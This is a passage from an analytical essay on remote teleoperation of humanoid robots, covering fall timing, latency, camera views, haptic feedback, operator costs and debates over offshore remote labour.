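*θ*(*t*) = *θ*₀ cosh(*t*/*τ*), where *τ* = √(*L*/*g*)

Here *L* is the height of the robot's mass above the ground and *g* is gravitational acceleration, 9.81 metres per second squared. With the mass 1 metre up, *τ* is 0.32 seconds. The hyperbolic cosine, cosh, soon grows almost exponentially, and the lean then doubles about every 0.22 seconds. The lean grows 15-fold, from 2 degrees to 30, in about 1.1 seconds.

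By then it is far too late to recover. A robot can correct a slight lean by pressing down with its toes, but a larger one requires a step. To stop the fall, the robot needs support ahead of its ankles at a distance equal to how far its weight has moved forward, plus the weight's speed multiplied by *τ*. That distance grows quickly:

| Time | Lean | Support needed ahead of the ankles |
|---|---|---|
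| 0 s | 2° | 3.5 cm |
| 0.4 s | 4° | 12 cm |
| 0.6 s | 7° | 23 cm |
| 0.85 s | 14° | 50 cm |
| 1.1 s | 30° | More than 1 m |

If a robot's feet extend 12 cm in front of its ankles and it is leaning forward by 2 degrees, it has about 0.4 seconds before it must step. Catching the lean at 1 degree adds only 0.22 seconds. A shove leaves less time because the robot is already moving.

Tests with Agility's Digit suggest that this simple model is roughly right. Prabhakaran, Grizzle and Mungai (2025), in *Standing Tall*, pushed a standing Digit in simulation and in the laboratory, and used software to predict whether it would fall. In simulation, the software took an average of 0.42 seconds to recognise a coming fall, and the robot would have hit the floor 1.17 seconds later. The total of about 1.6 seconds is close to the pendulum's 1.5. Switching to a recovery controller as soon as the software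 predicted a fall prevented 97% of the simulated falls, so a computer had enough time to react, at least when the robot was standing still.

### Adding a remote person

A remote person has to see the robot lean, react and send a command, and the robot then has to respond. Rough figures for each step are:

| Step | Ideal conditions | Ordinary conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Image reaches the operator | 0.05 s | 0.15 s |
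| Operator starts to respond | 0.2 s | 0.5 s |
| Command reaches the robot and it moves | 0.05 s | 0.2 s |
| Total | 0.3 s | 0.85 s |

The ideal figures come from research systems. *Teleopit* (2026) measured delays of 0.05 to 0.15 seconds on four paths of a humanoid control system over local Wi-Fi. *ExtremControl* (2026) puts human reaction time at about 0.2 seconds and describes a system that takes 0.054 seconds to turn a person's movement into the robot's. It also estimates from published videos that other humanoid systems take 0.18 to more than 0.7 seconds. The image delay for ordinary conditions matches Waymo's median for its US staff, and the half-second reaction to an unexpected lean is an assumption.

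In ordinary conditions, the robot would already need to take a half-metre step when the command arrived, and the operator would have to choose the right step. In ideal conditions, the operator would meet the 0.4-second limit with a tenth of a second to spare. But they would have to watch that one robot all shift, ready to react, and people are bad at staying that vigilant. An operator who first has to answer a request would probably need several seconds, as drivers do when they take back control from a car.

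Faster networks would not shorten the delay much, because most of it comes from the person, the cameras and the robot. *Earth to Moon Bilateral Teleoperation for Lunar Assembly* (2026) measured a median round trip of only 0.021 seconds over the public internet between two sites 760 km apart. A poor connection can make the delay much longer, though. In tests of a remotely operated medical robot, *Remote Teleoperation of Endovascular Robots* (2026) recorded median one-way delays of up to 0.39 seconds for commands and 0.52 seconds for video.

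The robot therefore has to balance itself. In existing research systems for whole-body teleoperation, the operator directs the hands, torso and walking while a local controller keeps the robot upright. If that controller fails, the operator can't restore the robot's balance, because their commands go through the same controller.

The robot must also manage its own fall when it can't recover. *SafeFall* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes software trained to take over once a fall is unavoidable. The causes of falls in its training data included control delays of up to 0.2 seconds, which is another reason not to balance the robot over the network. The fall predictor runs on the robot in under half a millisecond. On a Unitree G1 humanoid, the software reduced peak contact forces by 68% compared with an unprotected fall and prevented nearly all impacts on fragile parts, such as the head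 and hands. However, it protects the robot rather than bystanders, and a roll that spreads the impact could carry the robot towards someone.

A humanoid must also detect people and limit its force without remote help, because a remote person would react too late. A robot hand moving at 1 metre per second travels 85 cm in the ordinary reaction time of 0.85 seconds. The robot's own controller can reduce the force of a contact. In *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality*, the Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team (2026), from the Chinese company AGIBOT, had experienced operators open a door with a robot arm. The peak force in a typical attempt was about 120 newtons with stiff control and about 35 newtons with compliant control, which lets the arm give way when it meets resistance. The robot also needs its own safe response to a lost connection, since a remote person can't send it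 instructions while it is disconnected.

### What delay does to slower work

Delay matters less when nothing is about to fall, but it can make simple work very slow. In a simulation run by the Maniformer team, operators moved a robot's hand to a 2 cm target and turned it to the correct angle, with ten trials at each delay. This took about 13 seconds with no added delay, 26 seconds with a 0.2-second delay and 62 seconds with a 0.8-second delay. Operators overshot, waited for the picture to catch up and corrected themselves. Reducing the delay below about 0.1 seconds made little difference.

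Delay harms some tasks more than others. *ExtremControl* reports tests on a real G1, with ten trials per task at each delay. When the total delay rose from 0.05 to 0.2 seconds, the share of ping-pong balls the operator returned fell from 80% to 20%. The average time to stack cubes rose only from 7.6 to 10.1 seconds, and individual times varied so much that the true increase could be smaller or larger. For driving a mobile robot, *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (2025) found the first significant loss of speed and accuracy at delays of between 0.2 and 0.3 seconds.

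People can do some careful work despite longer delays. In the medical robot tests, three operators steered a guidewire to its target in 53 of 54 attempts, and a robot fault caused the only failure. The median time was longest for local operation, perhaps because of practice effects, so the tests provide no evidence that the network slowed people down. Recovering from a failed grasp is more like guiding a wire than returning a ping-pong ball, because the box stays where it is while the operator thinks.

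Low delay does not guarantee useful work. In *Towards Miniature Humanoid Tele-Loco-Manipulation Using Virtual Reality and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an operator using a small humanoid with a 0.22-second delay moved only two of six blocks correctly in ten minutes. The test did not include a shorter delay for comparison, so the delay may not have been the main problem.

### Narrow views and missing touch

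A remote person also has to find anything the robot drops. In *SPOT*, Fang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested three camera views with ten operators, seven of them novices, who each attempted every task 20 times with each view. In one task, a humanoid unexpectedly dropped an object while walking, and the operator had to recover it and carry on. In another, the robot started with its back to a light switch, and the operator had to turn it round, walk it over and press the switch.

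| View | Time for the dropped-object task | Success after the drop | Success with the light switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera outside the robot | 26 s | 79.5% | 8% |
| Narrow view from the robot | 32 s | 96.5% | 100% |
| Wide, stabilised view from the robot | 20 s | 98% | 100% |

The times include only successful attempts. Operators who used the outside camera became disoriented when the robot turned, so a warehouse's ceiling cameras may help someone locate a part but are a poor way to steer the robot. The researchers designed the wide view themselves and imitated the narrow one with the same camera, so commercial systems may differ. The result is still plausible, because people with the narrow view had to search for things the others could already see.

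*ViewVR* (2025) reports 78% success with a movable head camera and 63% with a fixed one, but operators found the movable camera more mentally demanding and frustrating.

Headsets can also limit how long a person can work. In the Maniformer study, operators felt discomfort after an average of 19 minutes in a virtual-reality headset, compared with 62 minutes at an ordinary screen. The headset average leaves out two sessions that lasted only three and eight minutes, and including them lowers it to about 16. A headset is therefore better suited to occasional rescues than to a full shift.

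Most remote operators can't feel what the robot is holding. In *ViHaTeleop*, Zhu, Lai and colleagues (2026) gave nine people rings that vibrated when the robot's fingertips made contact. Each person tried each of six tasks, two on a real robot and four in simulation, five times with the vibration and five times without it. With the vibration, the success rate rose from 67% to 80% for moving an egg, but only from 47% to 49% for a potato chip. In a simulated handover between two robot hands, the success rate rose from 51% to 67%, but the average time also rose, from 22 to 30 seconds.

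No single task showed a statistically significant improvement, which is unsurprising with nine participants. All six success rates rose, so vibration probably helps somewhat, although the six results aren't independent because the same people did every task. *SwapBot* (2026) reports faster work and more successes in brushing and cutting when 12 participants could see touch data on a display, but its main comparison also changed the rest of the control interface. Even with vibration, Zhu's participants failed in one of every five attempts to move an egg, so a remote person can be a clumsy replacement for a worker on site.

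A remote person is more likely to be in time when the task is picking up a sturdy part from the floor. In Maniformer's tests, picking up an object and placing it on a table behind the robot took a median of 36 seconds with hand controllers alone, and 17 seconds when a headset controlled the base and head and software moved the waist. Fang's dropped-object times are in about the same range, so half a minute is a reasonable estimate for a practised operator with good equipment, plus the time needed to answer the request and understand the scene.

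### What the operator costs

An operator paid $20 an hour adds $20 to a robot's hourly cost if they run only that robot, but $1 per robot if they help twenty. Agility's Digit robot costs $10 to $25 an hour, and an entry-level worker at Schaeffler's factory earns $20, according to *Humanoid Robots Work Factory Floors*. With its own operator, Digit would cost $30 to $45 an hour, which is hard to justify when a worker earns $20. With one operator per twenty robots, it would cost $11 to $26. Agility's figure may already include some remote support, in which case these totals count that support twice.

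If the robot works as fast as a person, one that costs $10 an hour breaks even with the $20 wage at two robots per operator, and one that costs $15 an hour breaks even at four. A robot that costs more than $20 an hour can't break even at any ratio. Employers also pay taxes and benefits on top of wages, which makes the robot somewhat more attractive, but slow work makes it less attractive by a larger amount. The Chinese manufacturer UBTech says its humanoids are only half as efficient as people, according to VnExpress' *Humanoid robots only half as efficient as humans*. At that speed, even a robot that costs $10 an hour, plus $1 an hour for remote help, costs $22 for work a person does in an hour.

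If each robot needs *r* interventions an hour, each takes *m* minutes and the operator is busy for a share *u* of the time, one operator can help 60*u*/(*rm*) robots. The table assumes an operator who is busy half the time:

| Interventions per robot-hour | Minutes each | Robots per operator | Cost per robot-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 60 | $0.33 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 20 | $1 |
| 6 | 1 | 5 | $4 |
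| 1.5 | 5 | 4 | $5 |
| 6 | 5 | 1 | $20 |

At Digit's reported 98% accuracy and one task a minute, an operator who fixed each error in one minute could cover 25 robots. If each error took five minutes to fix, the operator could cover only five. The time it takes to fix an error therefore matters as much as how often errors occur.

Leaving an operator idle half the time can cost less than keeping them busier. When each request takes one minute to handle, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of one minute if the operator is busy 50% of the time, and four minutes at 80%. If each robot makes 1.5 requests per hour, moving from 50% to 80% lets one operator cover 32 robots instead of 20, which saves about 38 cents in wages per robot-hour. But each robot then stands idle for another 4.5 minutes an hour, which wastes about $1.13 if a robot costs $15 an hour. Simultaneous requests cause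 much longer waits, as in the San Francisco blackout. If new packaging makes all 20 robots request help at once, the last one waits about 20 minutes.

### Should companies rely on remote help?

In *Teleoperation Minimizes Risk for Physical AI Ventures* (2025), ABI Research analyst George Chowdhury makes the commercial case for remote help, telling robot companies that "your hardware is commercially viable today—even if your AI stack isn't". A customer is more likely to try a robot if someone can rescue it, and the manufacturer can collect training data while the robot earns money. Chowdhury doubts that software will ever cover everything a general-purpose humanoid might have to do, so he treats remote help as permanent. He distinguishes full teleoperation from "telecommand", a form of remote assistance that lets one person help more robots.

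This argument is persuasive for failed grasps and unclear instructions. But Chowdhury also writes that a person can "intervene instantly" when the AI misbehaves, which is wrong for the failures most likely to injure someone. He acknowledges that his business case works only if the robots produce more than one person's work per operator. At $20 an hour, remote help can make a nearly autonomous robot profitable, but it does little for one that gets stuck every ten minutes.

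The training data may also be worse than he suggests. The Maniformer team found that robots trained on demonstrations with unnecessary detours kept about 90% of the extra distance. When 80% of the demonstrations contained detours, the robot took 29% longer to do the task. An operator who overshoots and corrects because of delay produces this kind of movement, so training on a rescue may not always improve the robot.

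Critics say remote help makes robots look more capable than they are. Just Tech's *Behind the Curtain*, an essay from a Social Science Research Council publication, describes a humanoid at a robot race with four engineers around it, two supporting a frame that would catch the robot if it fell and two steering it. DigiconAsia's *Academic report reveals hidden human labor in humanoid-robot demos* (2026) summarises an MIT Technology Review investigation that found similar hidden work behind stage shows and marketing videos. Crowe (2025), in *Teleop, not autonomy, is the path for 1X’s NEO humanoid*, sees "a major gap" between what 1X's home robot could do and the autonomy the company was promising for 2026.

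Companies can best answer this criticism by disclosing the remote help, as Chowdhury recommends. A factory that knows how many minutes of remote work it is buying hasn't been misled, even if the robot is immature.

The criticism that remote help moves labour elsewhere is harder to answer. Some companies already want people to control humanoids for ordinary work. *Operating a Humanoid With Your Body Is a Hot Job* describes workers near Shenzhen who wear headsets and motion trackers to operate robots intended for factories and convenience stores. Telexistence's operators in Manila, who help shelf-stocking robots in Japan, earn $250 to $315 a month, according to Outsource Accelerator's *Filipinos steer Japan’s robots as AI jobs move offshore*. For a 168-hour month, even one operator per robot would add less than $2 an hour in wages. A company could make money from a robot that needs constant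 help and would have much less reason to improve it.

Juan Paolo Villonco, whose company Astro Robotics employs the Manila operators, replies that Japanese shops struggle to find people to stack shelves. Human Progress' *Japanese convenience stores are hiring robots run by workers in the Philippines* adds that Japan has been cautious about expanding immigration. Remote work can benefit both the shops and the operators when jobs would otherwise stay empty. That defence is much weaker when a company uses remote operators to replace local workers who want the jobs. Chowdhury also points out that governments still have to settle worker protection and liability across borders. For example, they need to decide who is liable if an operator in one country injures a warehouse worker in another.

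McKinsey's *Humanoid robots* argues that "safety systems for fenceless operations must mature" before humanoids can be used more widely, and that humanoids currently succeed on predictable routes with repeatable tasks. Until then, a fence keeps people away from a falling robot, and staff on site can recover parts and restart machines. Schaeffler's factory has a similar arrangement. Wilkins reports in *Call The Sitter* that an Agility contractor watches Digit there during its eight-hour day.

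The strongest argument against a fenced humanoid is that a conveyor or an ordinary robot arm may do its one task more cheaply. A contractor paid $20 an hour to watch one Digit brings the robot's total cost to at least $30 an hour. If the contractor watches three, supervision still adds almost $7 an hour to the cost of each robot.

That is a good argument against keeping the arrangement permanently, but a weak one against using it as an interim stage, when a company expects to pay for evidence. A remote operator could still correct failed grasps for a whole group of fenced robots, while one employee on site dealt with falls and broken parts. Neither would need to react within a second to keep anyone safe.
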